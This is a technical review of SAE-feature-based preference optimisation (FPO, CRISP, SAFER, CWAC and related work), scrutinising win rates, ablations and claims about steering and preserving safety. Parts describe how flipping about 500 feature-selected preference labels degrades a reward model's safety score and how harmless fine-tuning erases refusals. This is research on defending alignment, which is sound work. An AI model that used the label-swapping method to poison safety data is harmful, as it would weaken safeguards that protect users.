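Yin and colleagues give no margins of error, but we can estimate them. If two models are equally good, the win rate over $n$ questions has a standard error of about $\sqrt{0.5\times0.5/n}$, which is 1.8 percentage points for AlpacaEval 2 (805 questions) and 2.2 points for Arena-Hard (500 questions). Ties would make it slightly smaller, and it is only a rough guide for the length-controlled figures, because those come from a fitted statistical model. FPO would need a lead of about 3.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 or 4.5 points on Arena-Hard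 to meet the usual threshold of two standard errors.

Four of the 30 win rates pass, all on AlpacaEval 2 with the 2B model: both against SFT, and the raw win rates against TDPO-1 and TDPO-2. Nine of the 30 are more than one standard error above 50%, one of them barely. If FPO were no better than the alternatives, about nine would still fall more than one standard error from 50%, but roughly half of those would be below it.

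Twenty-eight of the 30 win rates favour FPO, but the results aren't independent. Each column compares the same FPO answers with five sets of alternatives, so a lucky training run or a favourable set of questions would raise all five win rates together.

Length explains most of FPO's two leads over TDPO. With length control, its win rates fall from 54.4% to 51.5% and from 54.0% to 50.9%, so FPO probably wrote longer answers than the TDPO models and scored higher with GPT-4 Turbo as a result. Against DPO, length control raises FPO's win rate from 50.8% to 51.7%. The Arena-Hard figures aren't corrected for length. *RePO* (2025), which introduces another preference optimisation method, warns that longer answers may do better on Arena-Hard because it doesn't penalise length. Yin and colleagues don't report answer lengths.

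The standard error on MT-Bench depends on how much the score differences vary between questions. If those differences had a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error over 80 questions would be 0.22, and only the 0.5-point lead over SFT on the 2B model would exceed two standard errors.

Yin and colleagues also compared the 2B models at five sampling temperatures (a higher temperature makes a model's choice of words more random), using the first 100 Arena-Hard questions. They report that FPO beat the other methods at at least three or four of the five temperatures. But the standard error with 100 questions is 5 points, and if the results were independent, a method with no advantage would win at three or more of the five temperatures half the time.

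### The claim of a 5% improvement

The conference abstract claims an "above 5%" absolute improvement in win rate over state-of-the-art baselines. The first version of the paper, *Direct Preference Optimization Using Sparse Feature-Level Constraints* (Yin, Leong and colleagues, November 2024), makes the same claim and has the same table of win rates. The text of both versions gives a more exact figure, up to 5.08% on Gemma-2-2B.

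The raw AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 55.1% against SFT is the only entry in the table at least 5 points above a tie. The 5.08% is almost certainly this entry before rounding, minus 50, since 55.08% rounds to 55.1%. But the SFT model is the starting point for every method, not a state-of-the-art alternative. FPO's largest lead over another preference optimisation method is 4.4 points, or 1.7 points with length control.

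Yin and colleagues also describe the improvement on the 9B model as consistent but smaller. FPO did not improve on TDPO-2, with win rates of 50.2%, 49.9% and 49.5% and an equal MT-Bench score.

### Did training change the models enough to compare methods?

The differences may also be small because none of the methods changed the models much. With length control, FPO beat the model it started from only 54.7% of the time at 2B and 51.2% at 9B. The 9B result is within one standard error of no improvement.

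The other methods' win rates against SFT are not in the table, but the Bradley-Terry model gives an estimate. On the 2B model, FPO's odds of winning are $0.547/0.453\approx1.21$ against SFT and $0.517/0.483\approx1.07$ against DPO. Dividing the first by the second gives DPO odds of 1.13 against SFT, or a win rate of 53%. The same calculation gives between 53% and 54% for TDPO-1, TDPO-2 and SimPO. All five methods therefore seem to have produced a similar, modest improvement over SFT.

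Preference optimisation methods can differ much more than this. In the four settings that *RePO* covers, SimPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 2.0 to 9.9 points higher than DPO's.

The KL measurements also suggest that the policies stayed close to the reference model. In the first version of the paper, the axes of the KL plots for Gemma-2-2B reach about 0.75 nats. If the plotted values are sums over whole answers, as in TDPO, 0.75 nats over a 300-token answer would average 0.0025 nats per token. A model choosing between two words would diverge by about that much if its probabilities moved from 50% each to 53.5% and 46.5%.

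Yin and colleagues explain the smaller gains on the 9B model differently. They argue that 16,000 features decompose a small model's activations more thoroughly than a large model's, which makes the constraint more accurate for the small model. They could have tested this with the wider SAEs in Gemma Scope, but they report no such test. The explanation also isn't needed, because FPO's improvement over SFT was smaller on the 9B model too, which left less for any constraint to add. They also used different optimisers, Adam for the 2B model and RMSProp for the 9B.

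### Accuracy, variety and memory

For Gemma-2-2B, Yin and colleagues also measured accuracy on the preference data, the variety of the answers, and memory use:

| Method | Accuracy | Entropy | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 59.9% | 1.66 | 47.6 GB |
| TDPO-1 | 63.2% | 1.65 | 50.1 GB |
| TDPO-2 | 64.2% | 1.68 | 53.5 GB |
| SimPO | 63.4% | 1.64 | 45.1 GB |
| FPO | 64.1% | 1.68 | 45.5 GB |

Accuracy is the share of UltraFeedback pairs in which the policy assigns the preferred answer a higher per-token likelihood than the rejected one. FPO is 4.2 points ahead of DPO and level with TDPO-2. However, accuracy measures how well a policy has learned the labels and is a poor guide to the quality of the answers it writes. DPO has by far the lowest accuracy in the table, yet it came closest to FPO in raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 with the 2B model. Yin and colleagues call the measure training accuracy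 and don't mention a held-out set of pairs, so it may also reflect some memorisation.

The differences in entropy are tiny. If the unit is nats, an entropy of 1.64 is equivalent to choosing among 5.2 equally likely options, and 1.68 to 5.4. Zeng and colleagues had reported a large gain in entropy over DPO for TDPO, but with Gemma-2-2B and UltraFeedback, TDPO-2 gained only 0.02 and TDPO-1 was slightly worse than DPO. The two papers calculate entropy differently, so the absolute values aren't comparable, but the large advantage over DPO has disappeared. FPO matches TDPO-2 in a setting where TDPO-2 barely improved on DPO. Perhaps such cautious training caused little loss of variety even with DPO. Yin and colleagues don't report the SFT model's entropy, which would show whether this is true.

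FPO used 45.5 GB of memory and TDPO-2 used 53.5 GB, a saving of 15%, which is a little smaller than the paper claims. The first version of the paper gives the saving as 17.6% because it divides the 8.0 GB difference by FPO's memory use instead of TDPO-2's. The later version rounds this to about 17%.

Most of FPO's memory saving over TDPO-2 comes from avoiding TDPO-2's memory-intensive KL calculation, which DPO also avoids. DPO used 5.9 GB less than TDPO-2, and FPO saved only another 2.1 GB. SimPO used slightly less than FPO.

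These figures are averages over the first 1,000 training steps on one H100 GPU. Yin and colleagues accept the extra time needed to store the reference model's results because, they argue, running time is usually easier to find than hardware. But they don't report training times, so their evidence supports the abstract's claim of "much lower computational cost" only for memory.

### What changes when the penalty changes

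FPO differs from DPO in two ways, the length normalisation and the feature penalty, so a comparison between the finished methods can't show which of them matters. Varying the penalty alone is more informative. Yin and colleagues did this on Gemma-2-2B for four values of $\alpha$, with and without the stop-gradient on the preferred answer's drift:

| $\alpha$ | Accuracy, no stop-gradient | Entropy, no stop-gradient | Accuracy, stop-gradient | Entropy, stop-gradient |
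|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 64.1% | 1.630 | 64.0% | 1.652 |
| 0.5 | 63.7% | 1.642 | 63.6% | 1.680 |
| 1 | 63.4% | 1.666 | 62.7% | 1.682 |
| 2 | 61.9% | 1.643 | 62.1% | 1.679 |

A stronger penalty (larger $\alpha$) lowers accuracy. With the stop-gradient, raising $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers accuracy by 0.4 points and raises entropy by 0.028. Going beyond 0.5 lowers accuracy further and adds almost no entropy, which supports the choice of 0.5. The stop-gradient raises entropy by 0.016 to 0.038 across all values of $\alpha$, and lowers accuracy by 0.1 points at the chosen setting.

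The penalty therefore doesn't explain why FPO is more accurate than DPO. With $\alpha=0.1$, a fifth of the usual strength, FPO is still about 4 points ahead. Length normalisation is a likelier cause, because SimPO also uses it and reaches 63.4% without any penalty. A run with $\alpha=0$ would have settled this, but the paper doesn't include one. Yin and colleagues also give no win rates for these runs, so the penalty's effect on answer quality is unknown.

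The penalty was also small in absolute terms. In the paper's chart of feature drift after training, the axis ends at 0.10. With $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.1$, a drift of 0.10 on the rejected answer and none on the preferred one would change $u$ by $0.5\times0.1\times0.1=0.005$ and the loss by about 0.0025, compared with a starting loss of 0.69. A term this small can still influence training, because gradient descent uses the term's gradient rather than its size, and the changes in entropy suggest that it did. But the chart also shows that features hardly drifted under DPO, SimPO and TDPO, which have no feature penalty, so there was little drift for the penalty to prevent.

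The choice of layer had a larger effect than $\alpha$. Yin and colleagues put the SAE either on the residual stream or on the output of the MLP, the sub-layer that processes each token separately:

| SAE layer | Accuracy, residual stream | Entropy, residual stream | Accuracy, MLP output | Entropy, MLP output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 57.2% | 1.645 | 57.4% | 1.609 |
| 13 | 59.1% | 1.612 | 61.3% | 1.637 |
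| 19 | 59.7% | 1.644 | 62.4% | 1.654 |
| 25 | 63.6% | 1.680 | 63.4% | 1.671 |

At layer 7, FPO was less accurate than DPO and about 6 points less accurate than SimPO, so constraining features at an early layer was worse than not constraining them at all. Constraining several layers at once reduced accuracy further. Adding SAEs at layers 0 and 12 cut it to 51.4%, when guessing would give 50%.

Yin and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to the lack of a penalty gradient in later layers. This is puzzling, because those layers would be freer to fit the preference labels, and in the other ablation a weaker penalty made the policy more accurate. The scale of the features may partly explain the low accuracy, since it affects how strong the penalty is at a given $\alpha$, but Yin and colleagues varied $\alpha$ only at layer 25. A fair comparison of layers would tune $\alpha$ separately for each.

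FPO's chosen settings (layer 25, residual stream, $\alpha=0.5$, with stop-gradient) have an accuracy of 63.6% in the ablation and 64.1% in the main comparison, and the paper doesn't explain the gap. If it comes from chance differences between training runs, half-point differences between methods mean little. At 63.6%, FPO would be only 0.2 points ahead of SimPO and 0.6 behind TDPO-2.

### Replacing the feature penalty with a KL penalty

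The most informative comparison is between FPO and SimPO with an added KL term, because both are length-normalised but SimPO's KL term limits drift in output probabilities instead of features. If constraining features works better, FPO should beat this version of SimPO.

FPO had a higher raw win rate (51.8% against 50.8%) but a lower length-controlled win rate (50.2% against 50.6%). For two win rates on the same 805 questions, the standard error of the difference is at most about 2.5 points unless the results are negatively correlated, so neither gap is strong evidence of a real difference. FPO led only on the raw win rate, which suggests that its lead came from longer answers.

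Assuming the opponent was plain SimPO, FPO's figures match its AlpacaEval 2 win rates in the main table for Gemma-2-9B (51.8% and 50.2%), but not for the 2B model (52.2% and 51.1%). The comparison therefore probably used the larger model, where preference training of any kind had the least effect. That makes it a weak test, and a repeat on the 2B model would be more useful. The two methods may also differ in more than the penalty, because SimPO's margin is normally fixed while FPO's comes from the reference model.

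This comparison provides no evidence that constraining features produces better answers than constraining probabilities. It is consistent with the weaker claim that a feature penalty can replace a KL penalty without a noticeable loss of quality.

### What the experiments leave open

Yin and colleagues don't report repeat runs with different random seeds. The standard errors above account only for the choice of questions, so the true uncertainty is larger. AlpacaEval 2 also has too few questions to detect small differences. Separating a true win rate of 51% from a tie by two standard errors takes about 10,000 questions, twelve times as many as it has.

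The main experiment also measures little of the damage that a constraint should prevent. The paper reports entropy as a measure of variety, and length control adjusts for one misleading cue. But it has no results for the trained models on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics or coding, so it can't show whether FPO reduces the alignment tax. Arena-Hard does contain technical problems, but GPT-4 Turbo judged which answer was better, and the better answer may still be wrong. The paper also doesn't report the log-probability of preferred answers during training, which would reveal likelihood displacement. Yin and colleagues say in their summary for general readers that FPO can adjust specific behaviours "without harming overall performance". Their evidence that it can adjust specific behaviours comes from separate tests on selected features, and they would need the missing benchmarks to support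 the claim about overall performance.

There seems to be no independent replication of FPO, although I could easily have missed one among the baselines of a larger study. Later work with SAEs hasn't always started from FPO's loss. *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) trains a small adapter that acts through SAE features, also on UltraFeedback, but uses the SimPO loss on the grounds that it can match DPO without a separate reference model.

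## Can constraining chosen features decide what a model learns?

Constraining chosen features can make a behaviour much rarer or more common, but the best evidence for this comes from methods that suppress features or correct the preference signal. FPO's penalty, by contrast, only holds features near their reference values. Yin and colleagues report large effects from applying this penalty to chosen features, but most of those effects look more like the result of suppression.

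### Three ways to choose features

A trainer can score each feature by its activation on a topic, by the difference between preferred and rejected answers, or by its effect on the model's output. Suppose the aim is to find the features behind refusals, using pairs in which the preferred answer refuses to give weapons advice and the rejected one gives it. Here are invented scores for three features:

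| Feature | Mean activation | Preferred minus rejected | Effect on the log-odds of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 5.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Apologetic wording | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Start of a refusal | 0.4 | 0.3 | 3.0 |

A different feature comes first in each column. The "weapons" feature is active in both answers because they share a topic. The "apologetic wording" feature separates the answers well, but a model can refuse without apologising. The "start of a refusal" feature is active at only a token or two, so its average activation is small, but removing it would prevent most refusals.

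For FPO's selective tests, Yin and colleagues chose the 50 features that responded most strongly to single tokens from the target topic, then checked that these were also active on average across the target datasets. They don't mention comparing this with the features' activity on other topics. Without that comparison, features that are active in nearly all text can rank highly.

In *CRISP*, Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025) include such a comparison in their method for removing dangerous knowledge. They count the tokens on which each feature is active in a target set, such as virology abstracts, and subtract the count for a retain set, such as general biology. From the features with the largest differences, they keep those whose total activation is also several times higher on the target set. This second step filters out features that are common in both sets. For example, a general biology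 feature might be active on 900 target tokens and 500 retain tokens, and a virus feature on 450 and 20. The differences are similar, at 400 and 430, but if the activations are equally strong, total activation on the target set is 1.8 times that on the retain set for the biology feature and 22.5 times for the virus feature.

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, choose features by the difference between preferred and rejected answers. They trained reward models on about 102,000 preference pairs about safety and applied an SAE to the last token of each sentence. If $h_i^+$ and $h_i^-$ are feature $i$'s total activations in the preferred and rejected answers, its score is

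$$s_i=\frac{h_i^+-h_i^-}{h_i^++h_i^-+C}$$

The constant $C$ is the average of $h_i^++h_i^-$ over all features, and it stops rarely active features from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o then rated the top features from 1 to 5 for relevance to safety, and Shi and colleagues kept the 32 that scored 5.

A feature's topic label can mislead. GPT-4o described the highest-ranked feature as content that engages in or promotes harm, but its score of +0.59 means it was more active in the preferred answers, possibly because refusals that name the harm activate it. A trainer who chose features by topic might suppress this one as harmful and lose a signal of safe answers.

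The most direct way to measure a feature's effect is to remove it and see how the output changes, but this takes a separate run for every feature. Mu and Chen (2026), in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, estimate all the effects at once:

$$A_i=\sum_t f_i^{\,t}\,\langle \mathbf g^t,\mathbf d_i\rangle$$

Here $\mathbf d_i$ is the feature's decoder direction and $\mathbf g^t$ is the gradient of the output score with respect to the activation at token $t$. The estimate multiplies the feature's value by the output's sensitivity to it. In the table, "weapons" could have a value of 5 and a sensitivity of 0.02, while "start of a refusal" could have a value of 0.4 and a sensitivity of 7.5. Choosing the features with the largest values, as FPO does, finds the most influential ones only if the sensitivities are similar.

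Mu and Chen checked the estimate against exact removal on 30 documents. The two rankings agreed closely (mean correlation 0.976), but the estimated sizes were off by 38% on average. Mu and Chen use these scores to explain predictions after training, not to choose which features to suppress. Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026), in *ClasSAE*, also cite earlier evidence that describing a feature only by what activates it is incomplete, because this leaves out its effect on the output.

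### FPO's selective tests

Yin and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2B with FPO several times, each time constraining a chosen group of features or leaving it free to change. They used a learning rate of $2\times10^{-5}$, forty times the rate in their main experiments, so the policy could drift much further and the penalty had more drift to prevent.

| Measure | Without the constraint | Features constrained | With the constraint |
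|---|---|---|---|
| JSON accuracy, when asked for JSON | 46% | All format features | 3% |
| JSON accuracy, when asked for JSON | 46% | JSON feature | 4% |
| Answers in French | 80% | French features | 3% |
| Attack success rate | 30% | Safety features | 80% |
| Attack success rate | 30% | Harmful features | 5% |
| Positive sentiment | 65% | Positive features | 5% |
| Positive sentiment | 65% | Negative features | 93% |

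The attack success rate is how often attempts to get a harmful answer succeed, so a lower rate is safer. These differences are far larger than any in FPO's main comparison, and all are in the direction expected from the feature labels.

The tests also give some evidence that the constraints are selective. With only the JSON feature constrained, the model still followed instructions to capitalise text 73% of the time and to highlight it 55% of the time. With French features constrained, it still produced German 45% of the time and Italian 50% of the time. But the paper gives no scores for these other abilities without the constraint, so the size of the side effects is unknown.

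### Freezing or suppression?

A penalty on drift should keep behaviour close to the reference model's, so there is no reason to expect it to remove a behaviour that the reference model already has. The FPO paper gives neither the exact penalty nor the reference model's scores, so we can't tell whether its results fit this expectation.

Yin and colleagues describe the constraint as setting $\beta$ to 1 for the chosen features, and say that setting it to 0 removes the constraint. This can't be the $\beta$ in the FPO loss, which multiplies every term. If that $\beta$ were zero, $u$ would be zero for every pair and the policy would learn nothing. The paper doesn't write out a loss with a separate $\beta_i$ for each feature. The most natural version would weight each squared difference in the drift:

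$$D_{\mathrm{freeze}}(y)=\frac1k\sum_i\beta_i\big(\bar f_{\theta,i}-\bar f_{\mathrm{ref},i}\big)^2$$

A penalty that suppressed features would leave out the reference value:

$$D_{\mathrm{suppress}}(y)=\frac1k\sum_i\beta_i\,\bar f_{\theta,i}^{\,2}$$

Suppose a French feature averages 2 in the reference model and training raises it to 3. With $k=1$ and $\beta_i=1$, the freezing penalty is 1, and its gradient pushes the feature back towards 2. The suppression penalty is 9, and its gradient pushes the feature towards zero. If training had left the feature at 2, the freezing penalty would have been zero and the suppression penalty 4.

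Freezing could explain the French result if the reference model answered in French about 3% of the time and unconstrained training raised this to 80%. Preference data with a lot of French could cause that rise, but the description of the tests lists only the evaluation datasets, not the preference pairs. Freezing explains the JSON result less easily, because the reference model would have to fail at JSON about 97% of the time even when asked for it, and one epoch of preference training would have to raise its accuracy to 46%.

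The safety results are stranger still. Constraining the safety features raised the attack success rate from 30% to 80%, while constraining the harmful features lowered it to 5%. Suppose training changes each group separately, and the effects add up in log-odds. The three rates correspond to log-odds of −0.85, 1.39 and −2.94. Freezing the safety features raised the log-odds by 2.23, so the change in those features during ordinary training must have lowered the log-odds by the same amount. By the same reasoning, the change in harmful features must have raised the log-odds by 2.10. Removing both effects from the unconstrained result gives the reference model log-odds of −0.71, or an attack success rate of 33%. Freezing can therefore explain these results only if ordinary training strengthened both groups of features strongly, with effects that nearly cancelled out. The sentiment results also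 require large opposing changes, from a reference model that was positive about 27% of the time.

Suppression explains all seven results more simply. A model rarely writes French without its French features and rarely refuses without its safety features. If suppression is the correct explanation, the tests show that a trainer can switch chosen behaviours off, but not that FPO can protect behaviours the model already has. The reference model's scores and the average values of the constrained features after training would do much to settle the question.

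### Removing features during training

The FPO tests also lack a control that constrains the same number of unrelated features. Mu and Chen ran a similar control in a different setting. They trained classifiers to predict from hospital discharge notes whether a patient would die within 30 days, and tried to stop them from relying on formatting. A language model labelled the features, and Mu and Chen chose for removal only those it called artifacts in three separate runs, such as features for line breaks or for the placeholders that replace patients' names. During fine-tuning, they subtracted the contribution of every feature in the chosen set $S$ from the activation:

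$$\tilde{\mathbf h}=\mathbf h-\sum_{i\in S}f_i\,\mathbf d_i$$

This keeps the rest of the activation, including the part that the SAE can't reconstruct. As a control, they removed equal numbers of artifact features and mortality-related features. Removing artifact features improved the predictions and removing mortality-related features made them worse, so the effect seems to depend on which features training can use and not just on how many. But all their runs used a single random seed, and the gains over ordinary fine-tuning were uneven. The area under the precision-recall curve, a common measure when positive cases are rare, didn't improve significantly in any of the eight configurations in their main significance tests.

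Casademunt, Juang and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) in 2025. It also removes chosen concepts from the activations during fine-tuning. Mu and Chen describe it as a way to suppress unintended generalisations such as gender bias. Removal is stricter than a penalty because a removed feature can't help reduce the loss at that layer, however strongly the data favour it. The model can still learn to use other features that carry the same information.

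CRISP suppresses features by changing the model's weights. Ashuach and colleagues train an adapter, a small set of low-rank additions to the weights, with a loss that has three parts. The first is the average activation of the chosen features on target text, plus a small multiple of the average over all features. The second is the squared distance between the new and original activations on the retain text. The third is the same distance measured at the last layer on 20 sentences about subjects near the target, to keep the model's writing coherent. CRISP uses SAE features to choose what to suppress and raw activations to limit other changes. Unlike FPO's penalty, the second part also covers changes that the SAE can't represent.

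The experiments used questions from WMDP, a benchmark of knowledge that could help someone make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. The training involved no preference pairs. The table shows each model before and after CRISP:

| Model and subject | Target questions | Related harmless questions | MMLU | Fluency (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, biosecurity | 68.3% → 30.9% | 76.8% → 74.1% | 61.2% → 60.3% | 1.24 → 0.77 |
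| Gemma-2-2B, biosecurity | 55.3% → 29.7% | 55.3% → 54.5% | 46.3% → 46.3% | 1.07 → 0.92 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, cybersecurity | 41.0% → 29.4% | 54.0% → 53.0% | 61.2% → 58.9% | 1.27 → 1.14 |
| Gemma-2-2B, cybersecurity | 33.9% → 27.3% | 39.0% → 38.0% | 46.3% → 46.3% | 1.05 → 0.81 |

Guessing would score 25%, so CRISP removed most of the measurable advantage over guessing on the target questions. Scores fell by at most 2.7 points on related questions and 2.3 points on MMLU. The main harm was to fluency, which Claude Sonnet 4 rated on texts about subjects near the target. Fluency fell by more than a third for Llama in biosecurity.

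Ashuach and colleagues also tested RMU, which pushes the whole activation towards a random direction on target text. On biosecurity with Gemma, RMU lowered target accuracy to 27.8%, slightly further than CRISP did, but accuracy on related knowledge fell by 6.5 points, compared with 0.8 for CRISP. This supports the case for suppressing selected features instead of disturbing the whole activation. On cybersecurity with Llama, however, RMU preserved harmless knowledge better but removed less of the target knowledge. It left the MMLU score unchanged, and accuracy was 55.0% on related questions and 33.7% on target questions, compared with 53.0% and 29.4% for CRISP. Only CRISP has the term for coherent writing, so the use of features may not explain all the differences between the two methods' results. A low score on multiple-choice questions also doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone, because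 further training might bring it back.

### Correcting the preference signal

A trainer can also use features to change what preference training rewards, instead of constraining the model. The simplest way is to edit the data. Shi and colleagues scored every preference pair by how much more strongly their 32 safety features favoured the preferred answer. They then swapped the labels on the highest-scoring pairs, retrained the reward model, and tested it on RewardBench, which checks whether a reward model picks the better of two answers.

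When Shi and colleagues used features to choose 0.5% of the labels to swap, or about 500 pairs, the safety score of a 1-billion-parameter model fell from 92.3 to 83.1. Swapping 5% cut it to 71.8, while the score for ordinary chat rose slightly from 89.4 to 91.3. When they instead swapped the 5% of pairs with the largest reward gaps, safety fell to 77.7 and chat to 57.5. Random swaps left safety at 92.8. Choosing pairs by their features therefore targeted safety much more precisely than choosing them by reward. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the method could also be used to attack a preference dataset.

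Improving safety was harder than damaging it. Removing the lowest-scoring 4% of pairs raised safety from 92.3 to 94.2 for the 1-billion-parameter model and from 94.9 to 96.5 for a 3-billion-parameter one. These gains are small, and two of the paper's tables give different safety scores, 93.4 and 92.9, for what appears to be the same run with 8% removed. Shi and colleagues also tested only the reward models, not language models trained with them.

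Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, tested whether features can predict what DPO will change, using Llama-3.1-8B and Dolci, an open preference dataset. They grouped features that tend to be active together, because single SAE features are often very narrow. They also grouped the preference pairs by subject and looked for subjects in which the preferred answers activated a group of features unusually strongly. They compared each subject with the rest of the dataset because some features are more active in preferred answers across all subjects, for example because those answers are longer. They kept only differences that had the same sign in both halves of the data.

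Across groups of features, the predictions explained 90% of the variance in how activations changed between the model's answers before and after DPO. A second version, for effects tied to particular kinds of prompt, often only about 0.1% of the data, explained 58%. Both figures come from prompts in Dolci, so they don't measure how well the predictions carry over to other prompts. The analysis also found that some Dolci pairs reward answers that comply with unsafe requests, and safety benchmarks confirmed that DPO had made the model less safe.

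Bhalla and colleagues then tried to stop the model from learning such behaviours. Their starting point is that a reward adds up contributions from many concepts, so a trainer can subtract an unwanted one. If $s(y)$ measures how strongly an answer expresses the concept, the new reward is $r(x,y)-\lambda s(y)$. They call this reward shaping. Repeating the DPO derivation with the new reward replaces $u$ with

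$$u'=u+\lambda\big[s(y_w)-s(y_l)\big]$$

Suppose the concept is flattery, the preferred answer scores 3, the rejected one scores 1, and $\lambda=0.5$. At the start of training $u=0$, so $u'=1$ and the pair's gradient weight is 0.27 instead of 0.5. The policy learns less from this pair because flattery already accounts for part of the preference. If the two scores were swapped, the weight would rise to 0.73. When a fixed model supplies the scores, they have no gradient and only change each pair's weight, whereas FPO's penalty acts directly on the policy's features.

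They compared reward shaping with three alternatives. Data filtering removes examples or tokens that express the concept. Activation steering adds the concept's direction to the activations during training, so that the policy needn't learn to express it. Inoculation prompting asks for the behaviour in the training prompt and omits that request after training. SAE features were only one of several ways to detect a concept; others included linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations.

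The clearest test of selectivity involved formatting, because a program can count it exactly. DPO on Dolci made the model use more bold text, emojis, tables, horizontal rules and dashes. Bhalla and colleagues targeted one of these at a time and measured all five. Every method also reduced some of the styles it hadn't targeted. Filtering and reward shaping had smaller side effects with SAE features than with linear probes, which seemed to detect formatting in general. But using SAE features also reduced formatting less overall. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that the SAE splits a style into several narrow features, such as bold text in different kinds of document, so targeting a few of them misses the rest.

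Reward shaping worked best for safety. Across four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, it was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones. It also kept much of the general improvement from DPO. Reward shaping can push a behaviour beyond what the data support, whereas filtering can only remove a signal.

Experiments with activation steering showed that training can reduce a direction's effect on behaviour, a problem that could affect any constraint at a single layer. To strengthen a behaviour, a trainer can steer against it, so that the policy has to learn it more strongly to compensate. Bhalla and colleagues tried this by steering against a refusal direction while the model processed preferred answers. After training, the direction had less effect on whether the model refused. Some of the pairs rewarded compliance,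 and training may have fitted them by weakening the direction's influence. Adding the direction while the model processed rejected answers worked better, because it accounted for the unwanted preference for compliance without opposing it.

Narrower behaviours were harder to change. The team targeted flattery in physics conversations, questionable fan fiction, recognition of benchmark questions, and invented links to sensitive resources. The best method reduced all four on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant. One possible reason, based on the physics case, is that the model was already sycophantic before DPO and the dataset contained few clear examples of sycophancy outside physics. Increasing $\lambda$ only returned general sycophancy to roughly its earlier level, and very large values damaged general abilities.

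Making the model more playful was much easier. Playfulness rose steadily with $\lambda$, while scores on general tests fell roughly in proportion. Bhalla and colleagues attribute the difference to how cleanly the data and the model separate a concept from others. Their method treats concepts as independent, but flattery about physics combines a tone with a subject and overlaps with politeness and legitimate agreement.

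## Can feature constraints preserve safety during later fine-tuning?

Feature constraints can help an aligned model keep refusing harmful requests while it learns a new task, but the evidence comes from short runs of supervised fine-tuning, not preference optimisation. The main example is *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which introduces Coupled Weight and Activation Constraints (CWAC), a method that combines a penalty on SAE features with a restriction on weight updates. The penalty works on its own, but the weight restriction, which needs no SAE, is slightly more effective.

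### Why harmless data can weaken refusals

Developers often fine-tune an aligned model for a narrow task, such as sorting news stories by topic. Peng and colleagues cite earlier studies in which a few epochs of such fine-tuning erased refusals, even though the data contained nothing harmful. The model loses alignment while gaining an ability, which is the reverse of the alignment tax.

The task loss doesn't protect refusals, because the data contain no harmful prompts and every example rewards answering directly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the log-odds of a model refusing are a signal for harmful content minus a general readiness to answer. The signal is 5 for harmful prompts and 0 for harmless ones, and readiness starts at 3. The model then refuses 88% of harmful prompts and 5% of harmless ones. If fine-tuning raises readiness to 6, refusals of harmless prompts fall to 0.2%, which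 lowers the task loss. But refusals of harmful prompts fall to 27%, and this drop can't be detected from the training data.

### How CWAC works

CWAC adds harmful prompts to training, but only to check the model's internal features. Before fine-tuning, Peng and colleagues train a TopK SAE on about 100 million tokens, 30% from ordinary web text and 70% from harmful prompts that the aligned model refuses. They select 100 features as critical to safety and record their values on a set of harmful prompts. The paper doesn't explain how they ranked the features.

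At each training step, they run a batch of $B$ harmful prompts through the current model and penalise any change in the chosen features:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)+\lambda\,\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}\big\|\mathbf z_b^{\mathrm{current}}-\mathbf z_b^{\mathrm{baseline}}\big\|^2$$

The first term is the ordinary supervised loss, with one target answer $y$ for each prompt $x$ and no preference pairs. The second term keeps the features $\mathbf z$ close to their original values, with $\lambda=0.5$. FPO measures feature drift on its training answers, whereas CWAC measures it on separate prompts where safety matters.

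In each constrained middle layer, the weight restriction applies to the matrix that writes the MLP's output to the residual stream. Let the columns of $X$ be the inputs to this matrix when the model refuses harmful prompts. An update $\Delta W$ leaves the outputs for those inputs unchanged if $\Delta W X=0$. Peng and colleagues take the eigenvectors of $XX^\top$ with very small eigenvalues, which are directions in which the inputs have almost no component, and project each update onto them. For example, if harmful prompts always produced inputs along (1, 0), an update of (0.3, 0.5) would become (0, 0.5). The output for (1, 0) would stay the same, while the output for a task input of (1, 1) could still change by 0.5.

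The published algorithm projects the gradient, but the experiments use the AdamW optimiser, which rescales each entry of the gradient separately. This can undo the projection. If harmful inputs lie along (1, 2), a projected gradient of (2, −1) has no effect on them. On the first step, AdamW rescales it to roughly (1, −1), which does affect them. Projecting AdamW's final update instead would avoid this, and the paper's text can be read as describing that method.

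### Results on four models

Peng and colleagues fine-tuned four aligned models on sentiment in film reviews (SST-2), news topics (AGNEWS) and school mathematics (GSM8K). Each run trained for three epochs on 5,000 harmless examples. The harmful score is the percentage of answers to malicious prompts that a moderation classifier flags as unsafe. The table gives averages over the three tasks and includes the competing defence with the lowest harmful score. ASFT restricts weight updates to directions associated with safety, and SPPFT freezes layers that seem important for it.

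| Model | Harmful score, ordinary fine-tuning | Harmful score, best rival | Harmful score, CWAC | Task accuracy, ordinary fine-tuning | Task accuracy, best rival | Task accuracy, CWAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 52.45 | 18.88 (ASFT) | 10.81 | 85.04% | 78.12% | 85.12% |
| Llama-3-8B | 66.03 | 17.64 (ASFT) | 9.77 | 87.16% | 73.75% | 87.78% |
| Mistral-7B | 64.45 | 33.70 (ASFT) | 24.22 | 85.75% | 74.28% | 85.61% |
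| Gemma-2-9B | 42.23 | 19.69 (SPPFT) | 10.05 | 90.74% | 84.03% | 91.59% |

CWAC had the lowest harmful score in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task, and it kept task accuracy close to that of ordinary fine-tuning. It also lowered the harmful score when the training data included harmful examples with compliant answers. When half the SST-2 data was harmful, Llama-2's harmful score was 30.78 with CWAC, compared with 82.02 with ordinary fine-tuning and 45.82 with ASFT.

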